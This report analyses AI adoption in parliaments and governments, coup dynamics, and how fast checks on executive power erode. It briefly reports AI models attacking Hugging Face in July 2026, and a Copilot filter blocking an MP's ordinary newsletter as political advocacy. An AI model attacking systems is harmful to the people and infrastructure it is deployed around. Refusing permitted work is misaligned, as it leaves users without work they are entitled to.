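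An open model helps most with confidentiality. Twenty-two of the 33 parliaments named data protection or legal and ethical concerns. If the House had run a model on its own machines, no data would have gone to an unapproved cloud, which would have removed the stated reason for the 2024 ban. But the problem that stopped the UK rollout would remain until Parliament corrected its document permissions, because a model on its own servers could still show a researcher a privileged document that someone had shared too widely years earlier.

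An open model also protects an institution from its supplier's decisions. One parliament at the IPU meeting had lost its AI model two weeks earlier because the provider switched it off. In London, Copilot's safety filters blocked a member of parliament from writing a newsletter, apparently because they classified it as political advocacy, which is a large part of an MP's work. Davies says that parliamentary staff are investigating the filter with Microsoft. With a downloaded model, staff could change such behaviour themselves. This independence is convenient in normal times and could be decisive if the government put pressure on the supplier.

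Open models help less with shortages of money and skills. Officials at the IPU meeting named capacity as the main barrier to AI and funding as the second. Sixteen of the 33 European parliaments cited their budgets as a barrier, and seven cited a lack of technical expertise. An open model saves the licence fee, but somebody has to buy or rent the machines, install updates and fix faults. An institution with few engineers may find a commercial service easier to manage. The UK Parliament built an AI agent to sort one member's inbox, then decided not to use it because it was too expensive and complicated, even with Microsoft's tools. Open models simplify procurement only a little, because buying hardware or renting servers usually needs a contract too. On a classified network, the engineers would also need security clearance.

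Rules and liability hardly change with the kind of AI an institution uses. In November 2025, the administration of the Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament, adopted binding rules that cover AI from outside suppliers, AI built in-house and AI that uses open-source software. Judges remain responsible for their rulings whichever model helped them. Fear of blame slows adoption further. Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that government staff get little reward for trying something new and may be punished if it fails.

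### The adoption-gap argument

Lizka Vaintrob, of Forethought, argues that the US federal government is falling behind the private sector in using AI and will probably fall further behind. She cites evidence from early 2025 that private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and that public employees reported using AI less than most Americans. She expects the causes to persist, including scarce technical talent, complicated procurement, old computer systems and heavy legal requirements. Organisations that use AI successfully also gain money and experience that make further adoption easier.

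Her argument also has a mathematical part. Suppose the best available AI has capability *K*(*t*) at time *t*, and the government always uses what was available *A* months earlier. The gap is

*K*(*t*) − *K*(*t* − *A*).

If capability rises in a straight line, the gap stays the same for as long as *A* does. On Epoch AI's index, where the frontier gains 14 to 15 points a year, a government 27 months behind would always trail by about 32 to 34 points, roughly four times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If capability growth accelerates, the gap widens even when the delay stays the same. For example, if the longest task that AI can complete doubled every six months (an invented figure), a government two years behind might handle one-hour tasks while companies handled 16-hour ones. Two years later, the government would handle 16-hour tasks and companies 256-hour ones.

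Whether that matters depends on the job. An auditor checking invoices for duplicates gains little from a model better than the task requires, but an auditor trying to uncover fraud that a stronger model helped to hide may need something close to that model. So the argument is most persuasive where the watchdog and the people it watches are working against each other, as they usually are in a power grab.

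Vaintrob also worries about the balance of power within government. If only a few bodies have AI expertise, they can handle more work and may take on more responsibility, even if nobody intends to undermine the others. She reports that the Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts. So part of the government could become much more capable while the courts and legislature that are supposed to restrain it stay much the same.

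Some of Vaintrob's evidence is indirect. Job advertisements measure hiring better than use, and contracts leave out people who use free tools. Later findings from Gallup and Brookings only partly fit her account, because individual use in government has grown quickly while agencies still differ widely. She grants that the gap might not widen if AI progress stalled or adoption became a top national priority.

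*The AI Adoption Gap* discusses several dangers of faster adoption. Whoever controls a government's AI systems may be able to shape what they do, perhaps in ways that are hard to reverse. One of the paper's three reasons for starting early is to avoid a hurried rollout in a crisis, which would leave less time for testing and for building tools in-house. A critic replying on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the paper still needed to say more about the downsides, including government dependence on AI. That objection matters more for power grabs, because helping a civil service adopt AI may help a would-be autocrat who already runs it.

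### Adoption in an emergency

Emergencies can make adoption much faster. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff switched to an open model and, by their own account, used it to contain the attack very quickly. The parliament whose provider switched off its model had to find, test and validate another at short notice. In both cases people already knew how to use AI and had work ready for it. Hugging Face also had the advantage that hosting open models is its business.

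Political will at the top can have a similar effect. President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body, on 20 January 2025. According to Vaintrob, by 1 April it had used AI and had reportedly planned a chatbot for the agency that manages federal buildings and purchasing. She says such government efforts have had mixed success. Still, the example suggests that an executive can push AI through its own offices in weeks, while the bodies that check it are still getting legal advice.

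Pressure does not always lead to adoption, though. The House of Commons office that handles written questions has been receiving 500 or more on some days, compared with a historical average of about 300 a day. Developers spent several months working on AI tools to help. The search tool made duplicate questions much easier to spot, but the automatic editing tool made less progress. Davies reports that the office eventually dropped the editing tool and, as an emergency measure, applied fewer editing rules.

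Preparing tools outside government, as Vaintrob recommends, might not solve the problem either. A reader replying to *The AI Adoption Gap* on LessWrong pointed out that officials would still have to go through the usual approvals, purchasing and training during the crisis, and thought this might take as long as if the government had developed its own tools.

The reader is probably right about an office that has never used AI, but too pessimistic about one that has. If an institution already runs an open model and needs only a month to replace it, the defenders in the earlier calculation are ready in month 7 instead of month 33. The institution would need to have settled its permissions, hired its engineers and trained its staff before the power grab began.

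## How quickly is a coup decided, and when does it become hard to undo?

Plotters usually win or lose a coup within hours or days. The Soviet attempt of August 1991 collapsed after three days, and the Turkish attempt of July 2016 collapsed overnight. Winners may then take years to secure their position, and some fall to rival officers first. In the first few days, officers can stop a coup by declining to join it. After that, opponents usually need a second coup, a mass uprising or an election that the new rulers could lose to remove them from power.

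### What counts as a successful coup

In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne compiled a list of coups that has become standard among researchers. They count only overt attempts against the chief executive from within the state, and treat an attempt as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days.

Powell and Thyne call their seven-day threshold "somewhat arbitrary", but the main alternative is harder to apply. It would count a coup as successful if the conspirators installed a government of their choosing, and researchers rarely know what the conspirators wanted. After the 2005 coup in Mauritania, for example, its leaders held elections and banned members of the military from standing. The seven-day rule also lets researchers classify outcomes quickly. When an attempt began in Niger on 29 August 2026, Powell and Thyne provisionally added it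 to their online data and promised to code the outcome within a week.

The rule separates successful coups from failed ones, but it is a poor guide to how secure the new rulers are, because a junta that fell on the eighth day would still count as a success.

Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. Excluding Europe, which had only 12 attempts, regional success rates ranged from 45.8% in the Middle East to 55.9% in Asia. Attempts fell from roughly 12 a year in the 1960s to three at most by 2016, according to On the Media's *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*, a radio interview that drew on the same two researchers.

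These totals depend on what researchers leave out. Powell and Thyne started from 14 earlier datasets and rejected more than 800 supposed coups, often because they found no evidence of the event or no visible attempt to take power. They also omit 52 self-coups, and they exclude plots and rumours because governments sometimes invent these to justify repression.

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, uses a broader definition that includes plots and attempts to displace the leadership of any branch of government. Its data cover 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% with them. The total has grown partly because researchers reexamined old events. In one update, the Cline Center added 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded.

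### Why officers join the side they expect to win

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that most officers want to end up on the winning side of a coup, so each tries to work out what the others will do. He rejects the common views that a coup is like a battle, won by the stronger or more skilful side, or like a violent election, won by the more popular side.

Singh spent 300 hours talking with participants in ten coup attempts in Ghana and analysed attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Are military coups based on popular opinion?*, 2016). Most of the officers told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose, according to Orbach's review, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017). They were thinking about their own interests and their responsibility to their soldiers.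 They didn't want to sacrifice their men to a lost cause or start a civil war, which helps to explain why most coups involve little bloodshed.

Game theorists call this a coordination problem, a situation in which each person does best by doing what the others do. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, put a related version of the idea into equations. Suppose that a share *q* of the potential participants joins a coup and that the regime has strength *r*. The coup succeeds if

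*q* ≥ *r*.

A regime with a strength of zero or less falls even if nobody joins, and a regime with a strength above one survives even if everybody does. Between those values, the result depends on how many people join.

Someone who joins a winning coup gains *b*, and someone who joins a losing one pays a penalty *k*. If that person puts the chance of success at *p*, joining is worthwhile when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*k*, which means

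*p* > *k* / (*b* + *k*).

If the gain and the penalty are equal, an officer joins once success looks more likely than failure. If the penalty is four times the gain, he has to be at least 80% sure of success. His estimate of *p*, the chance of success, depends largely on what he thinks other officers will do, so a change in beliefs can decide the outcome even if no tanks have moved. In the simplest version of the model, where everyone knows the regime's strength almost exactly, either everybody joins or nobody does.

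On Singh's account, this is why plotters so often take over radio and television stations. A broadcast reaches many officers at once, and each knows that the others have heard it too. Plotters tend to use it more to claim that they have already won than to argue that their cause is just. According to Sutton's 2016 review, also titled *Seizing Power*, Singh calls this tactic "making a fact". An officer who doubts the claim may still act on it if he expects the others to believe it.

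*Power Lies Trembling*, a review of three books including Singh's, describes two Ghanaian cases in which private opinions and numbers mattered less than what everyone knew that everyone else knew. In 1978, almost all the senior officers wanted to remove the head of state, General Acheampong, but a meeting without him would have looked suspicious. They acted only after a letter from Acheampong criticising the command structure gave one general a reason to call meetings. In a later coup, Jerry Rawlings took power with fewer than a dozen armed soldiers. The government had broadcast warnings about him and pleaded with people not to cooperate, which made it look weak. Soldiers who did not know how many others supported him found it safest to stand aside.

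### Objections to the coordination theory

The theory fits the Ghanaian evidence well, but Singh may have generalised too far from it. Orbach points out that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana and that his data start in 1950, which leaves out the coups of interwar Europe and Japan.

One of these was the Japanese army revolt of February 1936, when more than a thousand soldiers under junior officers killed several leaders and occupied much of central Tokyo. The army's senior leadership was divided, and some undecided officers were starting to expect the rebels to win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. Few officers could defy a man they regarded as divine, and the revolt collapsed on the fourth day. Orbach concludes that ideology and civilian figures matter more than Singh allows.

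Singh could reply that every officer also learned from the emperor's order what the others would do. Both explanations can be true, because a society's beliefs help determine whose announcement people expect others to obey. Singh credits King Juan Carlos of Spain with defeating a 1981 coup by opposing it on television in military uniform.

The statistical evidence is thinner than the case studies. Sutton notes that it relies on two patterns, that higher-ranking plotters succeed more often and that coups do better where earlier ones have succeeded. Singh reads both as signs that officers expect such coups to win. But a general also commands more troops than a captain, so the first pattern fits the battle theory as well. Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, doubts the second, because officers could blame past failures on incompetent plotters. She also questions Singh's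 use of a 1967 attempt in Ghana, in which the plotters controlled the messages and nearly won before loyal mid-level officers arrested them.

Singh's most disputed claim is that public opinion has no effect on coups. Baker and colleagues, using an older edition of the Cline data, found that 71 of 82 coups with broad popular support succeeded, compared with 305 of 559 that were neither popular nor mere conspiracies. This large gap weakens Singh's claim but doesn't refute it, because crowds may gather when a coup is already winning, and the researchers treat these categories as a rough guide to participation.

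### Why about half of attempts succeed

The coordination theory explains who wins once a coup attempt has begun, but not why the share of attempts that succeed has stayed close to half while the number of attempts has fallen so much.

Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, proposes that the success rate of coups reflects the plotters' own choices. Plotters wait until their chances are good enough to justify the risk of execution. The success rate therefore measures how much risk they will accept to gain power, and is a poor measure of the strength of the regimes they attack. If a ruler becomes harder to overthrow, plotters wait longer or give up, and the remaining attempts succeed about as often as before.

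The condition for joining a coup helps explain why. Suppose that the leaders of a plot also compare a gain *b* with a penalty *k*, and move as soon as *p* reaches *k* / (*b* + *k*). If the gain and penalty are about equal, they move at a 50% chance of success, and half of such attempts succeed. Doubling the penalty would raise the minimum to two-thirds, so the regime would face fewer attempts, but a larger share of them would succeed.

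The rarity of coup attempts is consistent with this. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* compares 491 attempts since 1950 with more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), which gives a rate of about 4%. Would-be plotters evidently consider their chances too poor most of the time.

In Capozza's model, influence over the outcome comes from weapons, command and closeness to the centre of power, and extra supporters add nothing by themselves. This helps explain his claim that the actors with the least firepower succeed most often. He also expects undecided officers to move early, because winners purge the losing side. Ruthless plotters can benefit from this fear up to a point, but nobody wants to join a junta they fear too much.

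The model does not show that the success rate is fixed at one half. A different balance between prize and punishment would give a different rate, and the Cline data show how much the rate depends on whether researchers include plots. The rate has also varied over time, and in Powell and Thyne's data 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded. If a sudden opportunity raises the plotters' chances well above the minimum they would accept, their average success rate will exceed that minimum.

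If Capozza is broadly right, though, the success rate of coups is a poor test of any safeguard against them. A good safeguard would mainly prevent attempts, and lists of coups include only attempts that were made.

### How long an attempt lasts

The best-known datasets are little help in measuring how long coup attempts last. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* (2015) gives the day each event began and its outcome. The documentation of an older version of the *Cline Center Coup d'État Project Dataset* also lists a single date per event. A single date doesn't show whether a coup took an afternoon or two days.

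The German officers who tried to kill Hitler and overthrow his regime on 20 July 1944 began losing support within hours. In the early afternoon, while it was unclear whether Hitler was alive, they influenced many other officers by assuring them that the whole army had joined the plot. In the late afternoon, after Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler had survived, even supporters began to desert. A revolt in Japan lasted four days, partly because the generals wanted to avoid a battle in the middle of Tokyo.

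Both attempts failed, as did the Soviet and Turkish ones, so these four cases don't show how long coups typically last. Successful coups may well be shorter. Singh told On the Media that the stronger the plotters are, the quicker and more orderly the coup tends to be.

### The Soviet Union, August 1991

The Soviet plotters had a huge advantage in force. They included almost all senior members of the government, and the top military officers supported them. They removed the president, Mikhail Gorbachev, while he was on holiday, but Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, reached the Russian parliament building.

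From there Yeltsin gave a series of speeches asserting his moral legitimacy, while his allies spread rumours that the coup was falling apart. Orbach, following Singh, describes this as an extensive misinformation campaign. Yeltsin's side portrayed the plotters as feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting in large numbers. The plotters, who already distrusted one another, began to doubt that their troops would obey, and called off their planned attack on the parliament at the last moment. The coup failed after three days.

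Neither side managed to silence the other. The plotters could have attacked with the forces they had, but they came to believe that an attack would fail, partly because of false rumours. More accurate information might not have helped Yeltsin, since an officer who knew the true balance of forces might have stayed with the plotters.

*Power Lies Trembling* reasonably argues that if the plotters had captured Yeltsin at the start, he could not have won the contest over beliefs that followed. So the opening moves of the "battle" still mattered, because they determined who would be free to speak.

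The failure did not restore the old order either. The Soviet Union broke up in December, four months later.

### Turkey, July 2016

The attempt in Turkey began on the evening of Friday 15 July 2016. In a note about Singh's book posted at 8:35 that evening, Anderson (2016) wrote that the coup was apparently still under way. If that was Washington time, it was 3:35 on Saturday morning in Turkey. Soldiers had begun to surrender by later that morning.

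The plotters took over the state broadcaster, TRT, and had a newsreader read a statement. Singh told On the Media that the statement lacked credibility because it was anonymous and viewers could not tell who was leading the coup. Officers watching at home thus had little evidence that anyone powerful was willing to risk his life for the coup.

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was still free. Rumours on Twitter that he was in a plane over Germany, asking for asylum, could have persuaded people that he had already lost. But he appeared by iPhone on the private channel CNN Türk before soldiers shut the station down. Crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks, and all the major opposition parties condemned the coup.

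Orbach draws two lessons that count against Singh's argument. In a country with many television channels and internet services, plotters can hardly make victory look certain by seizing one station. Crowds also seem to have mattered, though Singh had thought them unlikely to stop a coup. Rabinowitz likewise notes that the plotters took over several media organisations and still failed. Singh would reply that the content and credibility of a message matter as well as control of the transmitter. A single case cannot show whether the president's escape, his appearance on television, the crowds or the opposition parties did most to defeat the attempt.

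Singh also thought it was too early to say whether social media would change the course of coups. Twitter spreads information quickly, he said, but it reaches people separately, whereas a broadcast lets each viewer know that everyone else is watching. The CNN Türk broadcast combined the two, with the president speaking through a phone and the television channel giving him a shared audience.

In both cases, the outcome depended on a trusted person reaching a large audience in time. Better analysis would have helped only if someone could have produced it within hours, with tools already running, and persuaded others to act on it.

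### After the first week

A coup also becomes hard to undo once officers expect everyone else to obey, because obedience is then the safest choice for each of them, even if most dislike the new ruler. This is why an unpopular dictator can last for decades. An officer who could have stopped the coup on the first night by staying in his barracks would now have to organise a conspiracy to remove the ruler.

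This suggests that the consolidation time for a coup is short, perhaps a few hours to a week. This range is a judgement, because nobody has measured when a coup becomes much harder to reverse. The time also depends on who is trying to reverse it. A court or newspaper may lose its chance within days, while rival generals may keep theirs for years.

New rulers are often vulnerable to such rivals. According to PRI's *When putsch comes to shove* (2022), Singh lists three factors that made countries vulnerable to the coup attempts of 2021 and 2022: a recent history of successful coups, low economic development, and a regime that was neither highly democratic nor highly authoritarian. In Baker and colleagues' data, countries that had a successful coup were an average of 5.7 years past their last change of regime, compared with 16.9 years for countries with no coup. This does not prove that age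 itself makes a regime safer, because countries with frequent coups differ in many other ways.

Ghana shows how widely the outcomes of coups can vary. After the officers removed Acheampong in 1978, his successor, General Akuffo, lasted 11 months before junior officers overthrew him and put Rawlings in charge. Rawlings handed power to an elected government within months, then seized it again at the end of 1981. He survived several coup attempts early in his rule, won elections in 1992 and 1996, and left office in 2001 after 19 years. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation, sets out to explain why some leaders who gain or extend power unconstitutionally last for decades and others only for days.

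### Whether elections follow

An election can undo a coup without a second coup. The political scientists Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans reported in 2014 that most successful coups before 1991 installed durable rulers, while most later ones led to competitive elections. They attribute much of the change to international pressure after the Cold War, when Western donors increasingly tied aid to democratic reform. Such pressure should also deter some plotters, because a plotter who expects to have to hold an election gains little unless he expects to win it. This fits Capozza's argument that coups depend on what plotters stand to gain.

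In 2016, George Derpanopoulos and three co-authors reached a gloomier conclusion about coups against autocratic governments. They found that democracies occasionally followed, but that new authoritarian regimes followed more often, together with more state violence against citizens. The two findings are compatible, since a junta can allow several parties to compete and still control the result. Marinov and Goemans asked whether competitive elections took place, while Derpanopoulos and his colleagues asked what kind of regime emerged.

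The aftermath of a coup also depends on the government it overthrows. *Political Man on Horseback* (Meyersson, 2016) found that coups against democratically elected leaders, unlike those against autocrats, tend to be followed by authoritarian institutions. So even if a coup against a dictator sometimes opens the way to democracy, as some researchers argue, that offers little reassurance to a country that is already democratic.

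The coups since 2020 may have weakened the pressure that Marinov and Goemans described. In the year to February 2022, plotters succeeded in Chad, Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso and Myanmar, and failed in Niger, Sudan and Guinea-Bissau. Singh, in *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, thinks this cluster revealed an erosion of the norms against coups that had developed after the Cold War, though he doesn't see it as contagion, since the countries were already prone to coups. Good Authority's *Are coups really contagious?* similarly suggests that recent successes may have taught plotters to expect little meaningful condemnation from abroad.

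Some of these coups were followed by elections that kept the same leaders in power. In Chad, Mahamat Déby, who took power in April 2021, won a presidential election three years later. In Gabon, General Brice Oligui Nguema led a coup in August 2023 and won the presidency in April 2025. A count of elections after coups would include both countries, even though neither election removed the man who had taken power by force.

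## How quickly can elected leaders and emergency powers remove the checks on them?

A leader who holds office can shut down a parliament overnight, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Adolf Hitler needed 52 days to take law-making power from the German parliament and less than six months to outlaw every rival party. Elected leaders who work step by step usually take longer. By one widely used measure, comparable damage took about four years in Hungary and about ten in Turkey and India. These periods don't measure how long opponents had to respond. South Korea's parliament defeated its president's attempted power grab within hours, while Hungarian voters removed their prime minister after 16 years.

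### One night in Seoul, one night in Lima

At about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea announced martial law on television. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the government. The martial law command banned all political activity, including the assembly's. Soldiers and police went to the parliament building, but many lawmakers got in anyway, some by climbing the fence. At about 1 a.m., the 190 members present, out of 300, voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it at about 4.30 a.m., six hours after his announcement.

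South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members of the assembly demands it. The assembly therefore needed only 151 votes and didn't have to wait for a court. It also needed soldiers to hold back. One commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to have the lawmakers dragged out, but the soldiers didn't do it. Live video from the building showed the country, including other officers, that the assembly was still meeting. The assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December 2024, and the Constitutional Court removed him on 4 April 2025.

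President Alberto Fujimori's party held few seats in Peru's Congress. On the evening of 5 April 1992 he announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and reorganising the courts, while troops surrounded the Congress building and detained leading politicians. Polls put public support for the move at around 80%, since many Peruvians blamed Congress for the economic crisis and the war against the Shining Path guerrillas. On 21 April, members of the dissolved Congress met elsewhere and swore in the vice-president, Máximo San Román, as president, but the army ignored him.

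Foreign governments had more influence. After the United States suspended aid and the Organization of American States protested, Fujimori promised elections. Voters chose a new Congress on 22 November, seven and a half months after the self-coup, but major opposition parties boycotted the vote and Fujimori's allies won a majority. In October 1993 voters narrowly approved a new constitution that let him run for re-election. He ruled until November 2000, when he resigned by fax from Japan during a corruption scandal.

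Yoon and Fujimori both used a television address and troops, and both faced a hostile legislature. But the Korean legislature met within three hours, had a clear legal power to end the emergency, and faced soldiers unwilling to use force. Fujimori was also popular, whereas most Koreans opposed martial law. Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most.

### Germany, 30 January to 14 July 1933

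President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, in a cabinet with only two other Nazis. Hitler immediately had a new election called. On 27 February an arsonist set fire to the Reichstag, the parliament building. The next day Hindenburg signed an emergency decree that suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly and let the police hold people without trial. The police arrested thousands of Communists. Even so, the Nazis won only 43.9% of the vote on 5 March and needed the support of a smaller nationalist party to form a majority.

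Hitler wanted a law that would let his cabinet legislate without parliament, even against the constitution. The law, known as the Enabling Act, needed a two-thirds majority. The government kept all 81 Communist deputies away, and 26 Social Democrats were in custody or in hiding. On 23 March, with stormtroopers in the hall, the Reichstag passed the act by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats opposed.

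Hitler's government quickly removed the remaining checks. A law of 7 April allowed it to dismiss civil servants who were Jewish or whom it considered politically unreliable. Stormtroopers occupied the trade unions' offices on 2 May, and the government banned the Social Democrats on 22 June. It made the Nazi Party the only legal party on 14 July, 165 days after Hitler took office.

Even this well-documented case is hard to reduce to a single consolidation time. Deputies lost their chance to stop Hitler lawfully 52 days after his appointment. Hindenburg could still have dismissed him, and the army might have enforced the order, until Hindenburg died on 2 August 1934, 18 months after the appointment, and Hitler took over the presidency.

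The measured length of Hitler's takeover depends as much on the starting date as on the end date. The 165-day count begins after other politicians had already weakened the checks for nearly three years. Chancellors had governed largely through presidential emergency decrees since 1930, and in July 1932 the national government took over Prussia, the largest German state, along with its police.

### Tunisia, July 2021 to July 2022

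President Kais Saied of Tunisia took a year to do what Fujimori announced in one evening. On 25 July 2021, after protests over the economy and the pandemic, he dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament for 30 days. He relied on an article of the constitution that allowed exceptional measures in the face of imminent danger, but also required parliament to stay in session and let the Constitutional Court review the emergency after 30 days. Tunisia had no Constitutional Court, because the parties had never managed to fill its seats.

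In August Saied extended the suspension indefinitely, and on 22 September he gave himself the power to legislate by decree. In February 2022 he replaced the council that oversaw the judges. More than half the members of the suspended parliament met online on 30 March and voted to cancel his measures, and he dissolved parliament the same day. He dismissed 57 judges on 1 June. On 25 July 2022, exactly a year after he began, voters approved a constitution that gave him far more power, with a turnout of about 30%.

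Tunisian members of parliament took eight months to vote against their president's emergency measures, while South Korean members took under three hours. By the time the Tunisians voted, President Saied had been ruling by decree for six months, and nobody who commanded any force was prepared to act on the vote.

### Whether states of emergency speed up decline

Leaders who want to escape the courts can usually begin legally. About 90% of the world's constitutions contain explicit emergency provisions, according to *State of Emergency* (2024), an economic analysis of emergency powers.

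In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if four democracies in 100 began to erode in a normal year (an invented figure), seven in 100 would do so in an emergency year. An earlier version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59%, so the size of the estimate depends on how the researchers set up the analysis.

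It is uncertain whether emergencies cause democratic decline. A leader who already intends to weaken the courts has more reason to declare an emergency, and a war or an economic collapse can lead to both an emergency and democratic decline. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and may also make it worse. Their result is about how often erosion happens, not how fast.

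Case studies give more evidence about speed. In *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, written after the 2019 declaration, Lührmann and Rooney point to Venezuela in 1999 and to Turkey. Erdoğan's government declared an emergency five days after the failed coup of July 2016 and kept it for two years. In that time it dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and won a referendum that moved most executive power to the president. The Israel Democracy Institute also links emergencies to faster erosion in a comparison of Hungary, India, South Korea, Turkey and Venezuela. Leaders seriously attacked the checks on their power in all five countries, so the comparison can show how leaders use emergencies but not how often emergencies end harmlessly.

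Illegality is an unreliable warning sign. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* finds that only 115 of 853 emergency declarations, or about 13%, were unlawful. Autocratic governments broke the rules more often than democratic ones. Declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. One possible reason is that governments sometimes skip demanding procedures. South Korea's rule may have worked better because it gave parliament a quick way to end an emergency that had already begun.

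### Measuring slow erosion

When a government weakens a check over years, no single date marks the check's end, so researchers score countries every year and look for declines. The best-known scores come from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. More than 4,200 scholars and other experts answer detailed questions about particular countries, such as how far the government censors the media, usually on a scale from 0 to 4. A statistical model then adjusts for experts who are unusually strict or lenient.

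V-Dem's liberal democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and has two parts. The electoral part covers the right to vote, whether voters choose their officials, clean elections, and freedom of association and expression. The liberal part covers limits on the executive from parliament and the courts, together with civil rights and equality before the law. If *E* is the electoral score, after a rescaling that lowers middling values, and *L* is the liberal score, the index is

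0.25*E* + 0.25*L* + 0.5*EL*.

The last term multiplies the two scores, so good elections add less to the index where nothing limits the winner. For example, if *E* is 0.8 and *L* is 0.9 (both invented values), the index is 0.79. If *L* falls to 0.6 and *E* stays the same, the index falls to 0.59.

### V-Dem's comparison with the United States

*Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual report (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), shows the United States' democracy score falling from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025 alone, the score fell by 24% and the country dropped from 20th to 51st of 179. A fall of that size took Viktor Orbán four years in Hungary, Aleksandar Vučić eight years in Serbia, and Narendra Modi in India and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey about a decade each. V-Dem's founder, Staffan Lindberg, said in an interview quoted in Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy*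 (2026) that Donald Trump had done it in one year.

The one-year figure is slightly too short, because about 0.04 of the 0.22-point decline came in 2024, before Trump returned to office, and the rest came in 2025.

The steepest part of the fall was in V-Dem's score for legislative limits on the president, which dropped from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year as experts judged that Congress had become unlikely to question or investigate him. The score for freedom of expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025. The score for judicial limits fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84. Federal judges blocked many parts of Trump's order on election rules, for example, and ruled against his orders targeting law firms.

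The electoral components stayed stable. V-Dem scores most of them only in election years, so the 2025 figures rest on the 2024 vote, which V-Dem considers free and fair. They do not reflect any worsening during 2025 in conditions for the next election. Hungary's figures include several elections held under Orbán, so the two countries' scores are not fully comparable.

The comparison also measures how long a country took to lose index points, which is different from how long the loss took to become hard to reverse. Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in April 2010. By the end of 2011 it had passed a new media law, constitution and election law, and had added judges to the constitutional court. In 2014 it won 67% of the seats with 45% of the vote. Opponents had less than two years to stop Orbán in court, although Hungary's score took more than four years to fall as far as the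 American one.

Much of the American decline, by contrast, comes from Congress not using powers it still has. A new majority could start using them on its first day. Other losses would take longer to repair. The administration dismissed the independent inspectors general at 17 or more agencies, and more than 300,000 employees left the federal government in 2025. So a fast decline can be easier to reverse than a slow one, if the next election is fair.

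El Salvador quickly lost its checks on presidential power without a military coup. After President Nayib Bukele's party won a two-thirds majority, the new legislature took the decisive step on its first day, 1 May 2021, by removing the judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. Four months later, their replacements allowed Bukele to run for immediate re-election, which the constitution had banned. He won a second term in 2024, and in 2025 Congress abolished presidential term limits. Nord and colleagues write that only military coups compare with the country's decline between 2019 and 2021.

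### Can expert scores be trusted?

Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, argue that part of the worldwide decline in democracy scores may reflect only the judgement of the experts who assign them. They found little decline in measures that require little judgement. Ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who had reached a term limit tried to evade it in 60 of 234 cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend over time. Governments jailed more journalists, but fewer journalists were murdered.

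Their explanation is that the experts' standards changed together. If every expert reads more alarming news about democracy and becomes a little stricter, the average score falls by the real decline plus the change in strictness. V-Dem's model can correct for one harsh expert among lenient ones, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time. The two researchers still believe that Hungary and Venezuela have backslid.

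The V-Dem scholars replied in Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*.

If experts had become more pessimistic in general, their scores should have fallen almost everywhere. But between 2012 and 2022, the electoral index clearly fell in 32 countries and rose in 11, while more than 100 showed no significant change. Pessimistic experts might also have lowered their earlier scores, but fewer than 1.4% of experts revised any, and those who did showed no consistent tendency to lower them.

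Knutsen and colleagues also criticise the alternative, because many supposedly objective facts need judgement too. In one elections dataset, two coders agreed in 83% of cases on average. Modern autocrats avoid the crude violations that are easiest to count, and a formal rule can mean opposite things in different places. Rafael Correa of Ecuador removed term limits to stay in power, while Erdoğan adopted them as part of a plan to centralise power. Freedom House, which also rates countries, makes a similar point in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, attributing the disagreement mostly to the range of things each side measures.

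The V-Dem scholars concede that their model probably could not adjust if all the experts on a country became stricter together. That may have happened with the United States, which experts scored in 2025 amid intense coverage of democratic decline, and many of them probably have strong feelings about its president. If they were stricter than the experts who scored Hungary's early years under Orbán, the gap between one year for the United States and four for Hungary would be too wide. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues tried to settle the general dispute over expert scores by predicting them from observable features alone. They found a later, milder decline than some of the original indices suggest.

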